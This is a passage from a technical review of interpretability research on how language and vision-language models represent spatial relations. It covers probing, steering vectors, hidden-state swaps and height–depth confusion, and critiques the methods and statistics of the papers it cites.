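|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 0.38 | 0.37 | 4% | 49% |
| Orientation | about 0 | about 0 | 2% | 28% |
| Program | 0.39 | 0.40 | 2% | 62% |

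The paper's main text gives different values for Qwen in two cases, about 0.25 for programs and below 0.15 for orientation. The best layers for relational and program problems were 19 and 20 in Qwen and 25 and 26 in Llama, around two thirds to four fifths of the way through the network. Llama's accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the required format. Its R² values are still about the same as Qwen's, so the decoded information evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

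Because of how the problems are constructed, word counts can do surprisingly well at predicting the relations that the model has to infer. An R² of 0.37 or 0.38 for these relations is therefore weaker evidence against a code for words than it seems. In the paper's example, the facts are "D is behind C", "B is left of A", "C is behind B" and "E is right of D", and the question is where E is relative to A. One "left" and one "right" cancel and two "behinds" remain, which gives the correct answer, "behind", without any information about which objects the facts connect.

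This works because every fact locates a new object relative to an earlier one, so all the facts on the path from the first object to the last point the same way. Counting goes wrong only when some facts are off that path. Suppose that there are S facts, of which D are on the path. For one coordinate, each fact contributes 1, −1 or 0, with an average square of v. The covariance between the word count and the true displacement is v·E[D], where E denotes the average, and their variances are v·E[S] and v·E[D]. So the word count alone achieves

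R² = (v·E[D])² / (v·E[S] × v·E[D]) = E[D] / E[S].

The paper's recipe attaches each new object to a random earlier one, except that the last object can't be attached directly to the first. With 3 to 10 facts, the path contains on average about 2.8 of 6.5 facts, which gives an R² of about 0.42. This calculation isn't in the paper, and details such as rejected examples could change the value somewhat. But 0.42 is higher than every reported result for relational problems, including the 0.24 to 0.27 for the instruction-tuned models in Chinese and Arabic. Those results are therefore consistent with hidden states that keep only a running total of relation words.

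The near-zero result for orientation fits this explanation too. Two left turns have the same effect as two right turns, so turns don't add up like steps along a line, and a linear function of the word counts barely predicts the final heading. But Qwen's answers were also close to chance, and the simplest explanation may be that it couldn't do the task.

The paper's causal evidence comes from two kinds of intervention. In the first, the researchers changed one instruction in a program, for example from "move left" to "move right", and recorded the model's hidden states. They then inserted those states while the model processed the original program. This moved its output towards the answer for the changed program, most strongly at layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. So the middle layers carry information that the model uses. But the inserted states reflect every effect of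 the changed instruction, including the change of wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate position.

The second intervention removed the most important spatial features found by a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy fell by 14.5% on program problems and 29% on orientation problems, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The orientation figure can't be in percentage points, because no model scored above 28% before the intervention. As a relative drop, it would take Qwen from 28% to about 20%, which is below chance. Losing knowledge of the heading seems unlikely to push accuracy below chance, so the removed features probably influence which answer the model prefers when it guesses.

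Only 12 to 18% of the features overlapped across the three kinds of problem, which is evidence against a single set of axes for all spatial tasks. But wrong answers to relational problems often had one axis right and another wrong, as one would expect if the model handles the axes separately. Separate running totals for "left" and "above" would also produce such errors.

### Layouts that a prompt only implies

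A prompt to draw a house on a hill doesn't give coordinates for either object. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) tested whether a model has a layout for the scene before it starts drawing. The study used eight open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters, trained on text and code but not on images. The models drew by writing short programs for a 24×24-pixel canvas.

The researchers divided the canvas into a 6×6 grid and measured how often each model's repeated attempts at a prompt drew something in each cell. They then trained a linear regression to predict these 36 frequencies from the model's hidden states for the prompt, before it had written any code. As a baseline, they trained the same regression on the prompt's words using TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rarer words. The relational problems had no such baseline. The hidden states predicted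 the frequencies better than TF-IDF in all eight models, with an average gain in R² of 0.164.

For two models, they also split the layout into a shared part (the average layout of the other seven models for the same prompt) and a model-specific remainder.

| Model | Layout predicted | R² from the prompt's words | R² from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | its own | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| GLM-4 32B | shared part | 0.29 | 0.55 |
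| GLM-4 32B | specific part | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 27B | its own | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | shared part | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 27B | specific part | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The hidden states predict the layout that any of the models would tend to draw for the prompt, but they don't help predict how this model will depart from it. Noise can't explain this failure, because one half of a model's attempts predicted the other half well, with reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.94. The model seems to make its specific choices as it writes the program.

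Word counts alone can't explain the shared part, but word meaning might explain more of it. The hidden states for "cottage" and "house" are presumably similar, so a regression can learn that prompts of this type fill the middle of the canvas, whereas TF-IDF treats the two words as unrelated. Averaging the prompt's token embeddings, which should capture some of this similarity, gave about the same result as TF-IDF (0.132 against 0.135). So the model adds something when it processes the prompt in context. That could be a coarse map or a good classification of what kind of picture to draw, and the two are hard to tell apart with 145 prompts.

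To test causation, Nedungadi and colleagues cut each program off after its first drawing command, added the model's own next command, and let the model continue. In another version, they changed the coordinates of the added command so that the shape landed in an area the original picture had left empty. This change raised the share of runs in which the model went on drawing from 43.8% to 84.6% for GLM-4 and from 2.5% to 41.2% for Gemma. A smaller shift, into an area the model was going to fill later, had a weaker effect.

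Only the digits in the code had changed, so the models must be sensitive to the geometry those digits describe, and not only to relation words. But Nedungadi and colleagues point out that they edited the text and not the hidden states, so we don't know whether the layout they decoded affects the models' response.

### One left–right axis or several

Even if a model represents position and not just wording, it may need a separate left–right axis for each frame of reference, and languages differ in which frame they prefer.

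In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. They class English, Spanish and German as favoring the relative frame; Chinese, Japanese and Korean as favoring the intrinsic frame; Arabic as favoring the absolute frame; and Thai as mixed. The benchmark also varies the frame within each language, with sentences such as "The cup is to my left", "The cup is to the north" and "The cup is in front of the toaster".

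Whenever a model scored above 40% on simple fact recall in a language, it scored less than half as high on questions that required changing the viewpoint. This would be surprising if the model had a full map of the scene that it could rotate, but it doesn't rule out spatial axes tied to one viewpoint. At least three native speakers per language took a sample of the test without being able to make notes, and they scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in every language, with skipped questions counted as wrong. Failure on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system has no spatial representation.

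Pan and colleagues grouped the languages by how well each model did in them. The groups were the languages written in the Latin alphabet, the East Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese and Korean), and Arabic and Thai. They attribute the grouping to how much training data each script has. But all the Latin-alphabet languages favor the relative frame and all the East Asian ones favor the intrinsic frame, so we can't use the grouping to tell an effect of script from an effect of frame.

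These results concern answers, and a model could give different answers in two languages while using the same axis in both. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* found that, inside the models, spatial information appeared at similar layers in English, Chinese and Arabic, but the features that mattered most for the answers overlapped little between languages. This suggests that a left–right axis extracted from English sentences may not be the one the model uses in Arabic. The evidence is indirect, because the paper lists separate autoencoders for each language, and autoencoders trained separately can divide the same information into different features. A direct test would be to extract the axis from English sentences and check whether it gives the right sign for Arabic ones.

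Varying the frame within one language would also help to separate position from wording. If a chair faces the viewer, "From your viewpoint, the cup is to the left of the chair" and "From the chair's viewpoint, the cup is to the left of the chair" put the cup on opposite sides, but both contain "left". Between these sentences, the projection onto an axis stays the same if the axis encodes the word and changes sign if it encodes the viewer's left and right. An unchanged projection might also mean that the axis represents the chair's own left in the second sentence, so the experiment also needs sentences with "right" that describe the same two scenes.

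In the behavioral study *Spatial Representation of Large Language Models in 2D Scene*, Wu and Deng (2025) described scenes with coordinates instead of relation words. They gave five older models, including GPT-4 and Llama3-8B, the positions of two objects on a 7×7 grid and asked them either to describe the relation or to rate how well "above", "below", "left" and "right" applied. Most of the models preferred vertical terms, as people do. People also find a term such as "above" most fitting for objects close to the vertical axis, but the models didn't show this advantage for positions along the axes.

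GPT-4 performed well on the relations except for "right". If it had projected the positions onto one left–right axis and used the sign, "left" and "right" should have been equally easy. The difference could arise later, when the model converts a position into a word, since "right" has several other common meanings.

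## What happens when a model is steered along an axis

A model can hold a relation in its hidden states without using it to answer. Suppose a toy hidden state has two numbers that both encode whether a cup is above or below a table, but the next layer uses only the first. A probe trained on the second number would always be right, but changing that number would not affect the output. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change its hidden states while it runs and see whether its answers change.

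### The steering formula and its settings

The usual method, which Tehenan and colleagues follow, is to replace a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the candidate axis and α controls how far to move along it. The result depends heavily on where the researchers add the vector, how large it is and how they score the answers.

A transformer computes its next word from the hidden state of the last token. A vector added there stays in the residual stream and can reach the output directly. But a vector added to "cup" in the middle of a question affects the next word only if attention carries its effect to the last token. The same vector may also do nothing if it is added in a layer where the model doesn't use that kind of information yet, or one where the model has already copied the information to another token.

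A large α can make an unimportant direction look important. In the toy model, most of the vector (0.1, 1) is in the second number, which the next layer does not use. Adding the vector with α = 1 changes the number that the next layer does use by 0.1, but with α = 50 the change is 5.

The same α can also mean different things in different papers, so the α = 5 used by both Wang and Xu (2026) and Kang and colleagues isn't comparable. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu multiply α by the average difference between the hidden states for two positions, so α = 1 moves a hidden state by that average difference. Kang and colleagues set the length of their vectors relative to the length of the hidden state.

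Steering can be scored by whether it raises the probability of "left" even slightly, makes "left" more probable than "right", or changes the answer the model writes. Each standard is stricter than the one before.

### Steering a text-only model

Tehenan and colleagues steered the model using directions they had found by PCA and mapped back into the full hidden-state space. They asked the model to name the direction in which an object lay, and added a vector at the final token, just before the model answered. They counted an answer as a success if its wording matched the target relation, and ran 100 trials per relation.

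| Target relation | Words in the phrase | Success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | 1 | 100% | 96–100% |
| below | 1 | 100% | 96–100% |
| to the left of | 4 | 100% | 96–100% |
| to the right of | 4 | 79% | 70–86% |
| in front of | 3 | 62% | 52–71% |
| behind | 1 | 5% | 2–11% |

Overall, 446 of the 600 trials succeeded, or 74.3%.

The six targets partly serve as controls for one another. After PCA, the vectors for "above" and "below" are almost exact negatives, so general damage to the hidden state can't explain why one always produced "above" and the other always produced "below". The six success rates also sum to 446%. If steering had no effect and the prompts were the same for every target, each prompt would give the same answer six times, and the rates would sum to at most 100%.

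That argument fails if the prompts differed between targets. If the prompts for "above" already described one object above another, for example, the model would have scored 100% without any steering. Tehenan and colleagues don't report the unsteered answers, which would settle this. They also don't report any trials with random vectors of the same length, or any test of whether steering one axis affects answers about another. They don't give the value of α or the layer used. Their confidence intervals cover only chance variation between trials.

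The two rates for "in front of" and "behind" sum to only 67%, so they could have occurred even if steering had no effect and the prompts were identical. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, whereas a simpler preposition corresponds to a single direction. Their results contradict this, since "behind" is a single word and did worst, while "to the left of" has four words and always succeeded.

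A strong preference for "in front of" over "behind" can't be the whole explanation either. The push towards "behind" failed on 95% of the prompts. If the model could only give these two answers, it would have answered "in front of" on all of those prompts despite the push. A push towards "in front of" should then have succeeded on at least 95%, assuming the prompts were the same and the two vectors were exact opposites. It succeeded on 62%, so the model probably often gave a third answer, perhaps the direction stated in the prompt.

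A more likely cause is that the front–behind direction was poor to begin with, since the probe vectors for the two relations were barely opposed before PCA. The scoring may also have contributed, if the model answered "at the back" and only "behind" counted as a match.

### A position or just a word?

Even the perfect scores for "above", "below" and "left" may not show that the model uses a spatial axis. The correct answer is the name of a direction, so a vector that only makes the word "left" more likely would also succeed.

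The output formula from earlier, in which the probability of a word y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), shows how easily this can happen. Adding αv to the final hidden state λ multiplies the odds of "left" over "right" by

exp(α v · (γ(left) − γ(right))).

Suppose v has a dot product of 0.5 with the difference between the output vectors for "left" and "right". With α = 10, the odds of "left" over "right" rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The model would answer "left" even if it had favored "right" by 100 to 1, whatever its hidden states contained about the scene. If the researchers add the vector in an earlier layer, the residual stream still carries it to the output unless later layers remove it.

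One remedy is to ask a question whose answer isn't a spatial word, such as "Which is higher, the cup or the table?" The answer is the name of an object, which a vector for "above" would not directly promote. A yes/no question such as "Could something fall from the cup onto the table?" would be a stronger test, because the model would have to infer the answer from the changed position. Tehenan and colleagues report no questions of this kind, so their results are equally consistent with the vector changing the object's position in the model's representation and with it only promoting a spatial word.

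### Swapping hidden states between mirrored images

Vision-language models make it possible to intervene without choosing a vector or an α. Kang and colleagues ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same left/right question. At one layer, they replaced some of the hidden states from the original run with those from the mirrored run, and let the model continue. They measured the effect as

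belief shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

where each P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original image. The value is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model responds as though it had seen the mirrored image.

Swapping the image patches had a strong effect in early layers that faded in later ones. Swapping all the text tokens had a weak effect in early layers that grew in later ones. Swapping only the names of the two objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that information about position moves from the image to the objects' names, then to other text tokens, including the last one.

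As a control, they swapped in hidden states from an image with altered colors. The belief shifts ranged from about −20 to 20, which they describe as noise. But belief shift is a ratio, and its denominator is close to zero here because changing the colors hardly affects a left/right answer, so even tiny changes produce large values. The raw change in probability would be a better control. A comparison with other words in the question is more useful, and there too the effect was concentrated in the objects' names.

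They also tried a question about color, using pairs of images in which the objects stayed in place but exchanged colors. Swapping the hidden states of "backpack" had no effect, but swapping those of the color words did, again in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues infer that a color word's hidden state encodes where that color appears, and that the model then matches this location to the backpack's. The swap doesn't establish this, because it replaces the color word's whole hidden state, which might link the color to the backpack without involving location.

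### Moving an object with its spatial ID

To test position more specifically, Kang and colleagues steered with spatial IDs. A spatial ID is the average hidden-state shift for objects in one cell of a grid. They added one cell's ID to the hidden state of an object's name and subtracted the ID of the cell's mirror image. In photographs where one object was to the left or right of another, adding an ID from the left or right side of the grid made the word for that side more likely.

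They then used the IDs most likely to reverse the answers of 11 models. An answer counted as reversed if the order of the probabilities for "left" and "right" changed. The median model reversed about 64% of its answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

The noise figure shows how disruptive the intervention is. If a perturbation left a model guessing between "left" and "right", about half of its answers would change, so noise would produce the 29.5% figure if it reduced 59% of the answers to guesses. Since guessing would change only about half of the answers, 64% is more than disruption alone would produce. However, the comparison somewhat favors the spatial IDs, because their figures come from the three layers in each model where they worked best, while the noise figures come from equivalent layers rather than the layers where noise worked best.

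The added vectors are also very long. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the hidden state. Subtracting the opposite ID makes the result even longer because that ID points the other way, although they argued that the subtraction roughly restores the original length. In a perfect 4×4 grid, the difference between the IDs of two mirrored cells in the outermost columns would be about 7 to 9.5 times as long as the hidden state, if they scaled both IDs the same way. Little of the word's original content would remain after normalization.

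The effect still depended on where they added the vector. In four models, adding the IDs to the objects' names reversed 46 to 81% of the answers, while adding them to the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed 15 to 48%.

The best evidence that spatial IDs do more than promote a word comes from questions about distance. Shifting an object to the right made "far" more likely when the other object was on the left and less likely when it was on the right, as expected if the object had moved. A vector that only promoted the word "far" would have made it more likely in both cases. Moving an object between two others also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked if it was between them.

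Steering can also correct errors. When Kang and colleagues added the correct spatial IDs to the objects' names at layer 1 of LLaVA, its accuracy on their synthetic images rose by 13.4%. In LLaMA, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, adding them in the middle layers improved accuracy by only about 1%. The correct ID effectively supplies the answer, so these results show that later layers can use a position they receive, but not that missing positions caused the original errors.

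### Steering one axis and asking about another

If a model has separate spatial axes, moving an object upward should change answers about "above" and "below" but not about "left" and "right". This is a stricter test than reversing an answer, because a vector that damages the hidden state or affects spatial words in general would fail it.

The axes can pass the test without being at right angles. In the slanted network from earlier, a step up adds (1, 1), and the next layer reads the horizontal position with (1, −1) and the vertical position with (0, 1). Steering with (1, 1) therefore changes only the vertical reading.

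Steering with the readout vector (0, 1) also changes the vertical reading by 1, but it changes the horizontal reading by −1, moving the object left. Tehenan and colleagues derived their steering vectors from probe weights, so if their model's axes are slanted, steering "above" could also affect "left", even though the model represents the two separately.

Kang and colleagues ran the test on only one of their 11 models, LLaVA. Changing the spatial ID horizontally had no visible effect on "above" and "below", and changing it vertically had no visible effect on "left" and "right" but did affect answers about depth. They call this analysis preliminary.

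Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B by blending. They took an image with one object to the left of another and mixed the vectors for both objects' patches with average vectors from an image showing a different relation:

V′ = (1 − α)V_left + αV_other.

Performance dropped clearly as the researchers mixed in more of "right", but not when they mixed in "behind". They conclude that left and right lie on one line and that behind is perpendicular to it. Their analysis treats front–behind as height in the image, so it compares horizontal and vertical positions and doesn't test a separate axis for depth.

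A right angle between left and behind predicts that performance will decline more slowly when left is blended with behind than with right, but it doesn't predict that performance will hold up for every α. Let left be (−1, 0), right be (1, 0) and behind be (0, 1). With α = 0.25, blending left with right gives (−0.5, 0), while blending it with behind gives (−0.75, 0.25). The leftward part shrinks half as fast in the second case and never changes sign. But at α = 0.5 the second blend is (−0.5, 0.5), as much behind as left. Beyond that point, a model choosing among all four directions should pick "behind".

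Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't depend much on the vectors they blended. When they replaced the patch vectors of one object with the average vector of the other, the probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858 or 0.830, depending on which object they replaced. They infer that the vectors of a single object are enough to determine the relation. But when they replaced the vectors of both objects with the average background vector, the probability was still 0.804. The model must therefore be able to get the relation from something else, perhaps from background patches that picked up information about the objects during vision encoding, or from the replaced patches' positions in the image. Inserting misleading positions can still harm a model's answers, even if removing the correct ones has little effect.

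Wang and Xu measured the two axes separately in two models, using photographs with left/right and above/below questions. They steered at the object's name in layer 16, counted how often the answer changed to the target, and subtracted how often it did so with a random vector of the same length.

| Model | Question | Extra changes to the target (percentage points) | Rise in the target's score (logit) |
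|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | left/right | 21 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | above/below | 6 | 0.17 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | left/right | 17 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | above/below | −1 | 0.06 |

Wang and Xu describe the vertical effects as weaker by roughly an order of magnitude. That is fair for LLaVA, but in Qwen the vertical effect is only 3.5 times smaller. They steered both axes at the same layer, so vertical steering might work better at another layer. The models may also have been more certain about "above" and "below", in which case steering of the same strength would change fewer answers. Wang and Xu add that horizontal vectors don't affect vertical answers and vertical vectors don't affect horizontal ones, but they give no figures.

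Their main experiment asks which quarter of the image contains an object, with the letters A to D as answers. In a related control, adding a vector for the other spatial axis raised the rate of target answers by at most 3.1 percentage points, compared with 8 to 33 for the correct vector. The effect therefore depends on which spatial vector is added. However, the low rate doesn't show that the horizontal half of the answer stayed the same, because a vertical vector could change "top left" into "bottom right" without producing the target "top right".

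### From the object's name to the answer

The lettered answers also help to test whether the vectors encode positions or just words. Wang and Xu estimated the vectors at the object's name, which comes before the options in the question, so the vectors can't contain the letters. For steering to change the answer from "A" to "B", the model has to combine the steered direction with the list of options. A vector for the meaning of "left" could also change the answer without representing a position, so the distance questions remain the stronger evidence for positions.

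Wang and Xu traced where the same kind of vector influences the answer by adding it at different tokens and layers. The table gives the results for InternVL3-8B, which has 28 layers, in percentage points above the random vector.

| Layer | At the object's name | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 17.7 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 38.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 45.5 |
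| 24 | 0.2 | 18.0 |

This pattern matches the mirror-swap results. By layer 20, intervening at the object's name is too late, presumably because the model has already moved the information to the last token. Janus-Pro-7B was an exception. Its vectors worked well at the object's name, but at the last token they mostly pushed answers away from the target.

Wang and Xu also argue that positions are present in early layers well before they affect the answer. Their evidence for this is weak. They relied on earlier work instead of measuring how well position can be decoded in those layers. On a second set of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B already showed an effect of 8 points at layer 4 and its largest effect at layer 8.

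The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the question ended with "Let's think step by step", steering the object's name changed almost no answers in eight of the ten models. This measurement used the scores of the four letters at the first step, when a model would normally begin its reasoning. Wang and Xu therefore repeated it in three models at the step where the answer letter appeared. Steering at layer 16 still raised the target letter's score in all three, but the extra changes to the target were 12.5, 1.1 and −0.5 points.

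When the prompt told the model to describe where it saw the object, the effect returned in all ten models. Wang and Xu attribute this to reasoning about the image. But that prompt also told the model to answer with only the letter, and the step-by-step prompt didn't, so the difference could come from the answer format.

When the models wrote out full answers, steering towards a wrong quarter lowered accuracy by about 9 to 21 points in nine of the ten models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 53.6%. The model named the target quarter only 12.5 points more often than when steered with a random vector, so some of the loss may come from general disruption.

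Janus was the exception, with an accuracy of 50% before and after steering. Wang and Xu treat it as their clearest case of a position that moves the scores but not the written answer. However, they steered Janus at layer 16 in this test. On their second set of photographs, the effect on its letter scores was 31.5 points at layer 12 and only 0.2 at layer 16, so the choice of layer may fully explain why its answers didn't change.

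The size of the step raises a broader doubt about how much the models normally rely on these directions. The next table gives the extra changes to the target, in percentage points, when steering is applied at the object's name with several values of α.

| Model | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.1 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 14.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
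| InternVL3-8B | 1.7 | 2.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 5.3 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 30.8 |

At α = 1, the vector moves the hidden state by the average difference between objects in two quarters of the image. In all ten models, this step changed the answers at most 5.3% more often than a random vector did. It should have changed most of the answers if the models got the position only from this direction at this token. They probably also get it from the image patches or from other directions in the hidden state, which a single step at one layer does not change.

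## Depth, the weakest axis, and its confusion with height

Steering a text-only Llama model towards "behind" succeeded in only 5% of trials. Depth is also the weakest axis in vision-language models, where researchers have found a likely cause. In most photographs, farther objects also appear higher up, so a model can often use height alone to answer questions about distance.

### Height as a stand-in for distance

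Min and colleagues derive the link from the geometry of a camera. Suppose a level camera is at height H above a flat floor, and its focal length is f pixels. A point on the floor at distance Z then appears

v = fH / Z

pixels below the horizon. With f = 1,000 and H = 1.5 meters, a point 2 meters away is 750 pixels below the horizon, a point 3 meters away is 500 pixels below it, and a point 10 meters away is 150 pixels below it. For objects above the camera the rule reverses, so the farther of two ceiling lamps is lower in the image.

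*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) checked the rule on photographs with depth-sensor readings. When one object was clearly lower than the other, it was closer in 76.3% of pairs. Among pairs that clearly differed in apparent size, the larger object was closer in only 58.1%.

Benchmarks have the same skew. Among the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, which uses indoor scenes, Min and colleagues counted 976 that follow the rule and 129 that break it. In another 101, the two objects are at nearly the same height. The rule gives the right order in 88% of the cases where it applies, so a model can get a good score by using it without perceiving depth.

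Questions that defy the rule might be difficult for other reasons, such as misleading sizes or hidden objects. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of rendered images of a square corridor with the camera looking down the middle. Each image contains two objects at fixed distances. Each object can be in any of 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling, which gives 256 arrangements. They rendered each arrangement 12 times with random colors, shapes, sizes and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images. The farther object is higher when both are on the floor and lower when both are on the ceiling, so height does not predict distance across the whole set.

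Each image had four yes/no questions about which object was closer or farther. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer when choosing between "Yes" and "No", so guessing gives 0.5. The EmbSpatial questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | EmbSpatial, follows rule | EmbSpatial, defies rule | SpatialTunnel, follows rule | SpatialTunnel, defies rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
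| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the tunnel, Qwen2.5-VL-3B relies heavily on height and does worse than guessing when the height rule fails. NVILA is close to guessing whether or not the rule holds, so its small gap isn't evidence of robustness. RoboRefer, a robotics model built on NVILA-Lite-2B, does much better. Its developers trained it on more than 20 million samples, including images with depth maps, so we can't tell which part of its training made the difference.

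Qwen3-VL-235B has a gap of only 0.07 in the tunnel and 7.3 percentage points on a third benchmark, CV-Bench-3D. Min and colleagues conclude that very large-scale pretraining can substantially reduce the bias. But the model's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench is 31.6 points, larger than that of any small model in the table. It may rely on height when a scene is cluttered and depth is hard to judge.

Min and colleagues also fine-tuned the three small models on 80,000 to 2 million spatial examples, and they say in their abstract that the bias grows with more data. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of question grew for Qwen2.5-VL, from 22.1 points before fine-tuning to 36.9 after 2 million examples, but shrank slightly for Molmo and NVILA. Only 129 questions break the rule, so each accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the small changes mean little.

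The tunnel removes height as a cue but leaves another, because distant objects in a corridor appear closer to the center of the image. A model that learned "nearer the center means farther away" could therefore do well without representing depth. This shortcut may have affected the strongest results. When Min and colleagues scored written answers instead of probabilities, GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right on 98% of the questions that follow the height rule and 92% of those that contradict it, compared with 67% and 55% without reasoning.

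Models also use size as a shortcut. In a version of the tunnel that varied the objects' sizes, the score of Molmo fine-tuned on 2 million examples fell from 0.89 to 0.64 as the farther object grew and the nearer one shrank. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) tested eight depth cues, including occlusion, texture and shading, alone and in pairs. Models ordered objects better whenever the cues included height or relative size.

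### Measuring coherence and entanglement

To see whether the confusion also exists in the hidden states, Min and colleagues used the swapped-question differences δ described earlier, with the sign reversed for one relation on each axis, such as "close". Axis coherence is the average cosine between all pairs of these N sign-corrected vectors:

Coh = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

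Suppose two "far" differences are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and one "close" difference is (−0.6, 0.8). Reversing the "close" difference gives (0.6, −0.8). The three pairwise cosines are then 0.6, 0.6 and −0.28, so the coherence, which is their mean, is 0.31.

With many vectors, the square root of the coherence is the average cosine between each difference vector and the direction they share. At a coherence of 0.65, a typical difference is about 36 degrees from the shared direction, and at 0.04 it is about 78 degrees away. Unrelated vectors would have a coherence near zero, so even 0.04 can reflect a real but faint direction.

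The vertical-distance entanglement index compares the average difference vectors for four relations:

index = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

The index is positive if "above" points towards "far" and "below" towards "close". If "below" is exactly opposite "above" and "close" is exactly opposite "far", all four terms contribute the same amount and the index is the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". In that case, an index of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for perpendicular axes.

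Without that symmetry, the index doesn't correspond to a single angle. For example, let "above" be (0, 1), "below" (0, −1) and "far" (0.8, 0.6). If "close" is (−0.8, −0.6), the index is 0.6, which is the cosine of the 53-degree angle between "above" and "far". If "close" is (−1, 0), the index falls to 0.3, although the angle between "above" and "far" is the same.

| Model | Horizontal coherence | Vertical coherence | Distance coherence | Entanglement index |
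|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million examples | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million examples | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Distance has the lowest coherence in all 16 models that Min and colleagues tabulate, at 0.04 to 0.18. Fine-tuning made the vertical axis much more coherent but barely helped distance. In Qwen3-VL-235B, which is not in their table, the peak values are about 0.65, 0.63 and 0.23, and the model's entanglement index varies between 0.3 and 0.7 in the upper layers. The horizontal vectors are close to perpendicular to the other two axes, so the confusion is specific to height and distance.

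A low index doesn't guarantee good depth judgments. Molmo-7B has the lowest index in the table, but its accuracy on EmbSpatial questions where the height rule fails is 25 points below RoboRefer's.

### What the two measures leave open

Min and colleagues report cosines near −1 between opposite relations and infer that the models encode them as opposite directions. But the swapped questions build in that opposition. They also make the symmetry used to get the 57 degrees a good approximation, whatever the model represents.

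The differences may also partly encode the answer word. Suppose the last token's hidden state encoded only that word, and the model answered both questions correctly for a fraction p of pairs and both incorrectly for the rest. The coherence would then be (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 0.04 for p = 0.6. The low coherence for distance might therefore be largely due to wrong answers about distance.

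Distance coherence measured on SpatialTunnel has a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on EmbSpatial questions where the height rule fails, and 0.80 with accuracy on the equivalent CV-Bench-3D questions. The measure therefore predicts performance on other images, but we would expect this if coherence partly measures how well a model answers depth questions. Most of the models are also fine-tuned versions of the same three, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

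The questions also differ between axes. The left–right and above–below pairs are simple swaps, but Min and colleagues had to build the distance pairs from four-option questions by randomly choosing one of the wrong options as the second object. This could explain some of the difference in coherence.

The index has a more serious problem, because it comes from EmbSpatial-Bench images, where far objects are usually higher. Imagine a model with perfectly separate axes, a unit vector u for "up" and a perpendicular unit vector w for "far", that records both relations whenever someone asks about distance. Each "far" pair contributes w + u if the farther object is higher and w − u if it is lower. If 81% of pairs follow the rule, 11% defy it and the rest have no height difference, the average is w + 0.70u. Its cosine with u is

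0.70 / √(1 + 0.70²) = 0.57.

That is higher than the index of 13 of the 16 models, even though the axes are at right angles. The same effect occurred in the earlier example, where object size affected a difference of means. Using equal numbers of pairs that follow and break the rule would remove it. The accuracy gaps are therefore better evidence of confusion than the index. Even a true angle of 57 degrees wouldn't be enough to cause errors, since later layers can separately read axes that aren't at right angles.

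### Depth in the patches, height in the answers

Zou and Marttinen looked for depth in the hidden states of the image patches instead of the last token. They averaged the vectors of each object's patches, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe to predict which object was closer. They trained it on rendered scenes in which neither height nor apparent size indicated depth, which avoids the problem with the index.

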